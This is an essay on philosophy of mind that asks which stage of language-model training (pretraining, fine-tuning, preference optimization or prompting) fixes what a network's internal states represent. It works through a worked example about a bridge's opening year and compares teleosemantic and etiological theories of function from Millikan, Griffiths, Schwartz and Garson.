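# Which stage of training fixes what a neural network's internal states represent

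## How selection could give a network's states content, and how language models are trained in stages

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. When text comes in, each layer computes a long list of numbers from the layer before, and the last layer turns its list into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The lists between the input and the output are the network's internal states. Researchers often report that a state represents something outside the network, such as the subject of a text or the truth of a sentence.

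A network's internal state is a list of numbers, and the numbers don't come with a description of what they represent. This raises an old philosophical question about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. According to teleosemantics, one family of answers, what a state represents depends on what past selection favoured it for, or favoured the systems that produce and use it for. Philosophers developed the idea mainly for animals, but a language model has a different kind of history. Its developers train it to predict text, then to imitate chosen answers, then to give answers that people prefer. After training, someone gives it a prompt. These processes favour different outputs, so anyone who applies teleosemantics to language models has to say which process determines what a state represents.

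### Content and the possibility of error

A state's content is what it represents, and therefore the condition under which the state is accurate. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, describes content in terms of truth conditions, which divide the ways the world could be into those that make a representation true and those that do not. For example, a belief has the content that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days. A theory of content must therefore allow for misrepresentation, in which a state has content but is inaccurate.

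The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) contrasts teleological theories with the crudest causal theory, which equates a state's content with whatever causes it. Suppose that Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Her belief should count as a mistake, but because the fox caused it, the theory makes its content "a cat or a small fox", which is true of the fox. Every other candidate error would widen the content in the same way, so no belief could be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It would arise for a language model too, because a state that meant whatever text activated it could never be wrong.

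Functions offer a solution because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Most teleosemanticists trace such functions to past selection. In 1991, Karen Neander defined an organ's function as doing what organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. An effect that explains a trait's presence in this way is called a selected-effect function. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. Theorists disagree about how far back to look, and on modern-history theories only recent selection counts. The resulting standard is descriptive, so saying that a heart is failing implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

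### The frog and its fly

When a small, dark object moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system, a set of motor mechanisms, responds by shooting out the tongue. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, calls the visual system the producer of the signal and the prey-catching system its consumer, or user.

Frogs still have prey-catching systems of this kind because those systems fed their ancestors. But the tongue brought in food only when the signal coincided with food. On Millikan's theory, this correspondence gives the signal its content, "there is frog food here now", because it explains the user's past success. If someone rolls a dark bead past the frog and the frog snaps at it, the signal is inaccurate, even though the eye and tongue did what they normally do.

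Neander starts from the system that produces the signal. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that past frogs had, and frogs' visual systems respond to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value. On her theory the signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, and the frog that snaps at the bead has made no perceptual mistake. The signal can still be wrong, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

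So selection supplies a standard of accuracy in either case, but the frog's signal is accurate about the bead by one standard and inaccurate by the other. This is because the detector responded to small moving things, which led to catches, then nutrition, then offspring, and every step helped selection preserve the detector. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, are content to leave the signal's meaning indeterminate in such cases.

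Papineau gives the user-based approach a general form. A user system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the purpose of that system is to achieve an end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls, which helps them to survive if an eagle is overhead, so the call represents an eagle. This holds even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. Selection can tolerate many false alarms because a needless glance upward does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal. The call's content depends only on the occasions when looking up brought a benefit, and false alarms bring none.

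The approach does not depend on genes either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau has appealed to learning, Fred Dretske to conditioning, and Justin Garson to differential retention, in which some items persist and others do not, though none of them copy themselves. Whether adjusting a network's weights belongs on this list is disputed. If it does, a network's earlier layers could count as the producer of a state, and its later layers, which turn the state into an output, could count as the user. This division may not be clean in such a densely connected system, but Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics does not use it.

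Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply the approach to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that a state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, has the function of carrying that information, and plays its part in the system because it carries it. They find the first condition easy to meet. A model that learns only from text never encounters uranium, but some of the people behind the text did, and most human thoughts about enriched uranium depend on the same sort of chain. The condition about function is harder to meet. They call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and success at it is measured entirely within language. A model might also have ultimate functions that it performs by predicting tokens, and describing the world correctly could be one of them. Whether it is depends on what the model's training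 favoured.

If selection gives a network's states their content, two networks with identical weights could differ in what their states represent because they acquired those weights in different ways. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, an accidental collision of particles produces an exact physical double of Davidson. On standard teleosemantics, the double's brain states have no content, because nothing selected them. Many people find this hard to believe. Some theorists, such as Bence Nanay, avoid it by defining functions without reference to history, and for them the order of a model's training stages matters only through its effect on what the finished model can do. Those who keep the historical account need to examine the stages themselves.

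### What each training stage reinforces

In an invented example, a bridge opened in 1912, but a misprint turned the year into 1921, and most web pages repeat the error. The person who wrote the fine-tuning demonstrations used a reliable source and wrote 1912. The people who rate the model's answers believe the bridge opened in 1931. A user then pastes in a short story in which it opens in 1941. The model is always asked what year the bridge opened, and for simplicity each year is a single token.

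During training, a loss function scores the network's output, with lower scores for better outputs, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. An update reinforces an output if it makes that output more probable in similar contexts. The success condition of a training stage is what an output must achieve for that stage's updates to reinforce it.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network works through a very large body of text. At each position the algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that actually comes next, then makes that token more probable and the others less so. The loss is

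$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right]$$

$\theta$ denotes the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid b)$ is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to $a$ after $b$. $D_{\text{pre}}$ is the body of text, $w$ is a text from it, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $w_{<t}$ is everything before that token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, $\sum_t$ is the sum over positions, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the minus sign makes the loss high wherever the network assigned the actual token a low probability.

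Suppose nine pages in ten misprint a year as 1921, the tenth correctly prints 1912, and nothing earlier on the page indicates which year will appear. The average loss at the position of the year is then lowest, at about 0.33, when the network gives 1921 a probability of 0.9 and 1912 a probability of 0.1. If it gave 1912 a probability of 0.99 and 1921 a probability of 0.01, the average loss would be about 4.15. Unlike the monkeys' false alarms, which bring no benefit, a false answer in pretraining is rewarded whenever it matches a false page.

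A network that has only been pretrained is also poor at conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about John McCain, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore add post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that changes the network's weights. They also use it to change which of its many possible answers a model gives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject.

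Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People, or nowadays often other models, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the network learns to reproduce them. Lambert notes that the loss function is the same next-token loss as before. Only the data change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

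$D_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The algorithm still compares the network's prediction with a text, and for the bridge, that text contains 1912.

Preference optimization replaces the single model answer with a comparison between answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to treat a preference as a probability. The usual way to do so, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and lets the difference between two scores determine how likely a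 rater is to prefer one to the other. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to supply the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

$D_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons. In each one, the rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The reward model has weights $\phi$, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

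The language model then produces answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective, which the algorithm now maximizes, is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

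$D$ is a set of prompts, and $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the model itself generates the answer; the dot stands for all possible answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the network after supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The reward model is reliable only on familiar texts, so without the penalty the model could drift towards odd texts that happen to score highly.

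Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of this problem, which shows how much depends on $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the model that best meets the objective, $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that after fine-tuning the network gives 1912 a probability of 0.80, 1921 a probability of 0.15 and 1931 a probability of 0.05. The reward model, trained on the raters' choices, scores 1931 at 1 and the other years at 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best model gives 1931 a probability of about 28% and 1912 about 61%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives 1931 more than 99.9%. This stage reinforces 1931 in both cases, but whether 1931 becomes the most likely answer depends on how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

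Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the last equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two scores matters there, so $Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w) - \Delta_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

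Here $\Delta_\theta(x,y)$ stands for $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer relative to the reference model. In the bridge example, $y_w$ is 1931 and $y_l$ might be 1912. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Updates then raise the probability of 1931 and lower that of 1912, with weaker effect as the model comes to rank the pair as the raters did. In both methods, the raters' approval determines which answers the updates reinforce, and raters can approve of false answers.

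In practice, developers often mix or repeat these stages. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model worse at some standard language tasks, and they countered this by mixing the pretraining objective back in, so the model was trained on two success conditions at once. Many developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. If the bridge question were used in this stage, training would reinforce whatever year was in the answer key. Lambert reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 on reasoning examples, then on checkable problems, then on about 800,000 further fine-tuning samples, and finally with checkable and preference rewards together. The last stage of training therefore differs between models. The stages also differ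 in size. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, though Lambert expects post-training's share to keep growing.

In-context adaptation, by contrast, changes no weights. The text of the prompt alters the internal states that the network computes, and these change the answer. The effect can be large. Raters preferred the answers of the biggest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues put a well-chosen prefix before the instructions to GPT-3, the figure fell to 71%. Two of them had competed to write that prefix, and the winning prefix was the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. This process selected among prompts and left GPT-3's weights unchanged. The story about the bridge likewise makes 1941 a likely answer while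 it is in the prompt, by cueing that answer without reinforcing anything.

### Four years for one bridge

| Process | What favours an answer | Year | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | It matches the next token on the page | 1921 on most pages | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | It matches the demonstration | 1912 | Yes |
| Preference optimization | Raters, or a model of them, prefer it | 1931 | Yes |
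| In-context adaptation | It fits the story in the prompt | 1941 | No |

Suppose that a single internal state, R, drives the answer, though a network may well use several. R takes a different value for each year that the model might print. In Papineau's scheme, the printed year is the behaviour B, and R represents the condition under which B achieves its end. The training stages in the table give B different ends, and the prompt suggests a further standard.

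If the goal is to match the page, the value of R that produces "1921" is accurate wherever the page goes on to print 1921. If the goal is to win the raters' approval, the value that produces "1931" is accurate instead. If the story sets the standard, the value that produces "1941" is accurate for as long as the story is in the prompt. No row of the table compares the answer with the year the bridge opened, though most people would probably say that R represents that year and that only the value that produces "1912" is accurate. Fine-tuning reinforced 1912 because the demonstrator had a good source. If the demonstrator had copied the misprint, the same loss would have reinforced 1921. A model that answers "1912" may therefore contain a state that is accurate because the bridge opened that year, or one that is accurate because a demonstrator would write that year.

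## Theories of function that count early selection and theories that count recent selection

Natural selection may favour a trait for one effect, stop favouring it, and later favour it for another. In philosophy of biology, theories of function differ on which part of this history fixes the trait's function. The same disagreement applies to a network whose training changes partway through.

### Counting any past selection

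*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defends a definition that Millikan first published in 1984. Roughly, an item has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items, those items did F partly because of the properties they passed on, and the item exists because they did F. Hearts, for example, exist because earlier hearts pumped. Neander's definition follows the same pattern, and neither definition specifies when the selection must have happened. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, quotes another of Millikan's formulations, in which selection need only have happened "at some point in this history".

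Taken literally, these definitions give the human appendix a function that nobody's appendix performs. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, explain that the appendix once housed bacteria that break down cellulose, and that natural selection favoured it in our distant ancestors for that reason. People no longer need to digest cellulose, so the appendix is now a vestige, a relic of earlier selection. If any past selection is enough, the appendix still has the function of helping with cellulose, and every healthy person has one that fails at its job. Biologists would say instead that it has lost that function. (Some researchers now think it shelters useful bacteria during gut infections, but that would be a different function.)

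Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, objected that Millikan's formulation did not separate working traits from vestiges, though he noted that Neander had the recent past in mind. Five years later, Buller reported that most defenders of historical theories also had the recent past in mind. The literal reading is therefore more a starting point than a widely held position. It still matters for language models because it leads most directly to the claim that whatever pretraining selected a state for remains its function permanently.

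Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba gave the beginning of a trait's history even more weight. They held that a trait is an adaptation only for the purpose for which selection first favoured it. Feathers probably spread because they kept animals warm, so on this view they are adaptations for warmth, and their use in flight is an "exaptation", a later use of an existing trait. Sterelny and Griffiths ask why only the first of many selection pressures should count, since flight explains the abundance of feathers at least as well as warmth does. They count a trait as an adaptation for every purpose it has served that helps to explain why it still exists.

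### Counting only recent selection

In the early 1990s Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith each added a requirement that the selection be recent. Schwartz (1999) criticizes both in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* but gives their reasons fairly. The requirement deals with vestiges. It also avoids basing functions on ancient events that are hard to reconstruct and may point to the wrong effect. For example, bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs some eels use to stun prey may have begun as sensors. Finally, the requirement fits the distinction biologists have drawn since the 1960s between asking what a behaviour is for and asking how it evolved.

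Godfrey-Smith's definition of 1994, as Schwartz quotes it, has five clauses. In slightly simpler words, an item m has the function of doing F if and only if:

1. m belongs to a family of items, T.
2. Members of T are parts of biologically real systems of type S.
3. Members of T copy a property, or a cluster of properties, C from one another.
4. Items like m exist now partly because selection in the recent past favoured earlier members of T, which added to the fitness of systems of type S.
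5. Selection favoured those members because they did F, and they did F by having C.

If m is your heart, T is the family of human hearts, S is the human body, C is the heart's structure and F is pumping. The references to a larger system are meant to exclude parts that benefit at the system's expense. Buller describes a fruit fly gene that disables sperm carrying the other version of the gene, so in males with one copy, 95–99% of the functional sperm carry it. Males with two copies are sterile or die young. Disabling the other sperm explains why the gene survives, but biologists do not call it the gene's function.

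On Godfrey-Smith's account, an episode of selection counts for less the further back it lies. "Relevance fades", he writes, and he denies that the recent past has a fixed length, such as a week or a thousand years.

Griffiths does define the period, based on how useless traits disappear. Animals that move into caves lose their eyes over many generations, because eyes take energy to grow and are useless in the dark. This can happen only if mutations produce smaller or simpler eyes. Griffiths therefore defines an "evolutionarily significant time period" for a trait as one in which, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect enough variants for the trait to shrink noticeably if it contributed nothing to fitness. A trait is a vestige relative to a function F if it has gone that long without contributing to fitness by doing F. It is a vestige without qualification if this is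 true of every function it once had.

He then calls a selective explanation "proximal" if selection acted during the latest such period, or would have acted if mutations had not been unexpectedly rare. F is a proper function of a trait in a type of system if and only if a proximal explanation of why some of those systems now have the trait must include F's contribution to their fitness.

The period depends on the trait and the population, so it can differ in length between two traits of the same animal. A trait can also keep one function while losing another. Darwin thought that primates first bared their teeth in preparation for attack and later did so to show anger. In humans the expression is a vestige with respect to biting, but it still has the function of communicating.

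Griffiths asks only for an explanation of why *some* animals have the trait, because selection can maintain a trait that is becoming rarer. Suppose every animal in a population settles disputes by posturing and retreats from a serious attack. When aggressive animals arrive, they do well at first, but as they multiply they injure one another more often, and the population settles into a mix of the two types. Retreating has become rarer, but it has acquired a function, since the remaining animals that retreat are there because they avoided injury. Griffiths uses this case to argue against a version of Neander's definition that required a trait's share of the population to have grown.

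### Useful traits without recent selection

Natural selection requires heritable variation that affects fitness. Schwartz objects that a useful trait may have lacked such variation for a long time, and that selection itself may have removed it. If losing a trait is disastrous, selection favours genetic arrangements that produce it reliably despite mutation. Schwartz cites an experiment in which Stearns and Kawecki inserted pieces of DNA at random into fruit flies and found that the traits most important to fitness varied least. On a strict recent-selection theory, the most important organs are therefore most at risk of having no function.

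Selection may also maintain a trait that is useful for one thing because of another effect it has. Suppose a mutation gives some birds feathers that are slightly worse for flying and worse at keeping in heat. If those birds die of cold in the nest, selection has preserved the better feathers because they keep in heat, not because they help with flight. In a similar case, biologists believed a mouse gene called Syk was crucial to the development of certain immune cells, and they bred mice without it to check. Most of the mice died before or soon after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain Syk for its effect on blood vessels, regardless of its role in immunity.

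Godfrey-Smith accepted that if traits persist mainly through inertia, many claims about modern-historical functions will be false. Schwartz replies that requiring recent selection greatly increases the risk of such errors, because useful effects that selection has never favoured are much rarer than useful effects it has not favoured recently. Biologists also lack the data to tell whether selection was recent, so if they needed evidence of it before calling an organ a heart, they could almost never do so.

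His alternative, the continuing-usefulness account, separates two things that the recent-selection theories run together. A trait has the function F at a given time if and only if

- natural selection produced, modified or maintained the trait at some earlier point because doing F contributed to fitness, and
- doing F has recently made an important contribution to the survival and reproduction of organisms with the trait.

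For Schwartz, a trait's function can come from ancient selection as long as the trait has been useful recently. The eyes of naked mole rats therefore don't have the function of seeing, because they haven't recently helped any mole rat see. Like Godfrey-Smith, Schwartz doesn't define "recently" and expects few borderline cases.

One reply on behalf of the recent-selection theories is that mutation never stops, so some variation must always be present, and Schwartz comes close to conceding this. Kraemer (2014), in *Revisiting recent etiological theories of functions*, thinks he should not have. Some people taste a chemical called PTC as bitter, and others hardly taste it at all. Most of the difference comes down to one gene. Tasters are probably also better at avoiding similar chemicals in cabbage and broccoli, which can harm the thyroid of someone who gets little iodine. Kraemer imagines an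 isolated population of 1,000, short of iodine, in which selection has already made everyone a taster. The gene has 1,002 base pairs. About two thirds of mutations in it change the resulting protein, and Kraemer assumes that 72% of those do harm. With one published mutation rate, the expected number of harmful mutations in each generation is

$$1{,}002 \times (2.2 \times 10^{-8}) \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.72 \times 1{,}000 \approx 0.01$$

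Kraemer estimates that one such mutation occurs every 96 generations, or about 2,400 years. A lower published rate gives one every 19,250 years. Even when the mutation occurs, the person who has it might have no children for reasons unrelated to taste.

For all that time nothing selects for tasting, yet no biologist would say that tasting had stopped being for the avoidance of toxins. Godfrey-Smith must therefore let "recent" cover thousands of years, at least in this population. Kraemer thinks Griffiths's theory has a problem too, although Griffiths defines the period by how often we expect mutations, so it would lengthen automatically. But if the period is that long and the islanders began to buy iodized salt, tasting would keep its function for thousands of years after it had stopped protecting anyone, which the recency requirement was supposed to prevent. Schwartz's account does better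 here, because tasting keeps its function while it protects people and loses it soon after the salt arrives.

Buller would drop the selection requirement. On what he calls the weak theory, a hereditary trait has the function F if it contributed to ancestors' fitness by doing F and so helped to bring about its own reproduction, even if it never had a rival. He argues that selection explains how common a trait is in a population, whereas an individual has the trait because its ancestors survived and passed it on. His theory sets no time limit, though, so unless he adds one, it also faces the problem of the appendix.

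### Functions without reproduction

All these definitions concern things that reproduce or are copied. Neurons don't reproduce and aren't copied, but some neurons, and some connections between them, last longer than others because of what they do. Garson sees no good reason to deny them functions just because they are retained rather than reproduced. In his generalized theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. The theory also covers learning by trial and error. If a piercing cry becomes an infant's habit because it brings the father more reliably than a softer one, then the cry has the function of attracting him.

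Rocks on a beach also undergo differential retention. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because of their hardness, but nobody thinks a rock malfunctions when it wears away. Garson first answered this objection by saying that the rocks are not a population, since one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind against each other. Garson then required each member of a population to interact with many others, and critics offered rocks in a tumbler as a counterexample. His latest definition says that members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using a common resource, as animals do at a water hole. Rocks in a tumbler damage each other but do not use up anything that other rocks need.

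Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, criticized an earlier version of this restriction and accepts that the rocks have a function. Biologists do not agree on what a population is, and standard models of selection often leave out interaction. For example, if two strains of bacteria multiply at different rates in more broth than either could use, selection still favours the faster strain. Bourrat concludes that resisting erosion is a real but uninteresting function of a rock's hardness. Where nothing multiplies, a useful change cannot spread and later changes cannot build on it, so the process never produces anything as complex as an eye. He suggests measuring how much adaptation a process has produced and treating function as a matter of degree.

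Garson grants that he had not justified his choice of definition. He now argues that functions are supposed to be facts independent of anyone's interests. A population defined by real interactions among its members meets this standard, he says, but "the wolves of Idaho" does not, because it depends on where someone draws a line. He also argues against accepting that rocks have functions, because he thinks a definition of function should roughly fit what biologists say, and biologists do not describe rocks as malfunctioning.

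His theory suits a neural network in one respect, because training keeps and adjusts a state without copying it. But to apply the theory, someone would have to say what a network's states compete for. Bourrat's reason for dismissing the rocks is hard to apply to networks, because successive updates to a single network do build complex structure.

### The theories applied to a sequence of training stages

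None of these authors was writing about language models, so applying their definitions to training means counting an update as a round of selection and helping the network meet a stage's success condition as contributing to fitness. The verdicts below rest on the assumption, not defended here, that gradient updates are a form of selection.

Suppose that pretraining produces a state R that makes the network give the year that web pages print for the bridge. Call this effect F. Training then continues in one of three ways:

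- **(a) The same effect.** The developers keep mixing web text into later training, and updates still reward F.
- **(b) Silence.** They train only on computer code. The bridge never comes up, and updates neither reward nor penalize F.
- **(c) A conflicting effect.** They train on the choices of the raters who favour 1931, so printing the pages' year now lowers the reward.

| Theory | (a) Same effect | (b) Silence | (c) Conflicting effect |
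|---|---|---|---|
| Any past selection (Millikan and Neander, read literally) | F | F | F, plus the new effect if training adapts R to it |
| Godfrey-Smith | F | F, with less and less support as training goes on | F fades; the new effect is R's function if it explains why R is still there |
| Griffiths | F | F, until an unused state would have decayed; after that, R is a vestige | F for a similar period; then R is a vestige relative to F, though it may have the new function |
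| Schwartz | F | None, once F has gone unused for long enough | F lapses; the new effect counts if training has favoured R for it and it is still useful |
| Garson | F | F, unless only recent retention counts | Possibly both F and the new effect, in conflict |

Garson's row needs a qualification because his definition mentions no period, although he describes the traditional theory he is extending as concerned with recent selection. He accepts that functions can conflict. Evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, and a person's own learning can give it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. By the same reasoning, R could have both the function of matching web pages and that of pleasing raters, and it would fail at one whenever it succeeded at the other.

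Schwartz's objection is not visible in column (a), where the theories agree. If the network already gives the rewarded year a probability of 0.999, the next-token loss at that position is only about 0.001, and the resulting updates are tiny. R is still useful, but training has almost nothing left to correct. There may then be too little recent selection to satisfy a theory that requires it, as there is among Kraemer's tasters, whereas Schwartz's theory requires only recent usefulness.

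Griffiths's and Schwartz's accounts differ most clearly in column (b). Code and bridges have little to do with each other, so training on code might leave R almost undisturbed. Griffiths measures time by how soon a useless trait would decay, and a state that nothing disturbs might never decay. R would then keep its function through a million updates on Griffiths's account, but lose it much sooner on Schwartz's, because it would have helped with nothing during that training.

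The new effect in column (c) is not obvious. Griffiths imagines pigeon breeders who select for long tails because they wrongly believe that long tails make pigeons faster. He distinguishes the functions of artifacts, which depend on what designers believe they are choosing, from biological functions, which depend on what a trait actually does. The tail's function as an artifact is speed, while its biological function is to fool people into thinking it useful. The raters are like the breeders in that they prefer 1931 because they think it is true. If a trained network is an artifact in Griffiths's sense, preference optimization could give R the function of reporting when the bridge opened, and R would be failing at it. If R's function instead depends on what its outputs did during training, its function is to produce years that raters believe.

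### What "recent" could mean for a network

A network's recent past could be defined in several ways, most simply as its last training stage. But developers repeat and mix stages, so the boundaries between them depend partly on how developers label them. If a company ended with a brief round of fine-tuning to make the model's answers shorter, every state would lose the functions it had gained in earlier stages under this definition, including states that the last round hardly affected.

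Counting only a fixed number of final updates would avoid the question of where a stage begins, but it would make functions unstable. If the last thousand updates happened to contain no geography, the model's states for rivers and capitals would have no function, though they might have regained it if training had run for another day. To prevent this kind of instability, Griffiths insisted that functions should not fluctuate wildly with temporary changes in the environment. Godfrey-Smith's refusal to name a fixed time also supports avoiding a fixed number of updates.

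That leaves the last updates that affected R. An update shifts nearly every weight a little and so alters nearly every state, but only updates whose size or direction depended on R's effect on the output could maintain R's function. If R has no influence on the model's answer to a programming problem, the update from that problem cannot be a response to what R does, even if it alters R by changing weights that R shares with other states. In biological terms, such a change is closer to mutation than to selection.

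In Griffiths's definition, the accidental disturbances determine how long R would last if it were useless, and a response to R's effects must have occurred within that period. Suppose that a useless state like R would decay over 5,000 updates. If all of post-training took 2,000, the last part of pretraining would still be recent for R. Another state in the same network might decay within 500 updates if it were useless, and its function might come entirely from preference optimization. Under a modern-history theory, therefore, the stage that matters need not be the last one, and it might differ from state to state. To apply the theory, researchers would have to measure how quickly unused states decay under each kind of training.

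When the developers stop training and release the model with its weights frozen, R's function doesn't change if any past selection counts. On Griffiths's theory, the period stops advancing because frozen weights produce no variants, so R keeps whatever function it had at the last update, or remains a vestige if it was already one. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, the relevance of past selection fades with time, and this fading also stops if time is measured in updates. But if time is measured in years, a model stored unchanged on a disk would lose its content, which is hard to believe because it would give the same answers when someone ran it again.

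Schwartz's account provides no such fixed point, because on it R's function depends on whether F has been useful recently, and after release there is no training loss for F to reduce. One could say that only usefulness in training counts, so that the relevant period also ends with the last update. Or one could count usefulness to the people who run the model, who keep some models in service and retire others. Models compete for customers and processors, which fits Garson's idea of a common resource better than rocks in a tumbler do. This competition selects whole models, so it could give R a function only if R made a difference to which models survived. But if customers dropped the rivals that got such dates wrong, R could acquire a function that no training stage had given it, without any change to the weights.

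## The view that pretraining fixes content

If a state keeps the function it first acquired, the first stage of training is the best candidate for fixing its content. Pretraining builds most of the states that later stages use. When fine-tuning begins, a network already responds to text about rivers, dates or people with distinct internal states, and later training mostly adjusts those states or changes how the network uses them. A defender of this view can accept that only recent selection counts, because on Griffiths's theory the end of pretraining can still be recent for a state that decays slowly.

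The best support for the view comes from an observation in Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 was already an impressive chatbot and outperformed earlier models, including fine-tuned ones, on a range of language tasks. Fine-tuning therefore isn't why these models are impressive, and Grindrod thinks it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether they have content.

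He thinks that pretraining plausibly does not give a model functions that involve the world, and that a language model's internal states therefore lack the kind of content that mental states have. (He does think that the model's words are meaningful, but only because they belong to a language that people already use.) Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has no bearing on whether its states have content, since many simple organisms have states with content and do nothing impressive. They are defending post-training, but their reply also means that nobody can establish the pretraining view by pointing to the size of pretraining, and that a defender of the view has to say what pretraining selects states for.

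Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a case that isolates what pretraining could contribute. Two networks have identical weights, but one went through pretraining and post-training, while the other reached those weights through pretraining alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. On their view, the second network has whatever content pretraining can supply but lacks the content that the first gained from preference optimization. How much content the second network has depends on whether pretraining selects states for tracking the world or only for tracking text.

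### Tracking the world as a means of prediction

In the 2025 revision of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can select for tracking the world, at least in some domains, and so give a model ultimate functions beyond next-token prediction. The argument runs as follows:

1. There are vastly more ways of describing a state of the world than there are states of the world to describe.
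2. A network can lower its loss by memorizing the sequences it meets, or by representing the hidden causes behind them and working out from those which words are likely.
3. The second method needs far fewer parameters, and the saving grows with the number of descriptions per state of the world.
4. Training therefore favours internal states that track the hidden causes.
5. Those states are in the network because they track those causes, so tracking them is their function.

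Coelho Mollo and Millière support the third and fourth steps by citing a result by Delétang and colleagues that predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem. A token that the network gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token that it gave 1/1,024 takes ten, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that when a structured process has produced the text, the most efficient code follows the causal structure of that process. The equivalence does not imply this further claim, which needs evidence from real networks.

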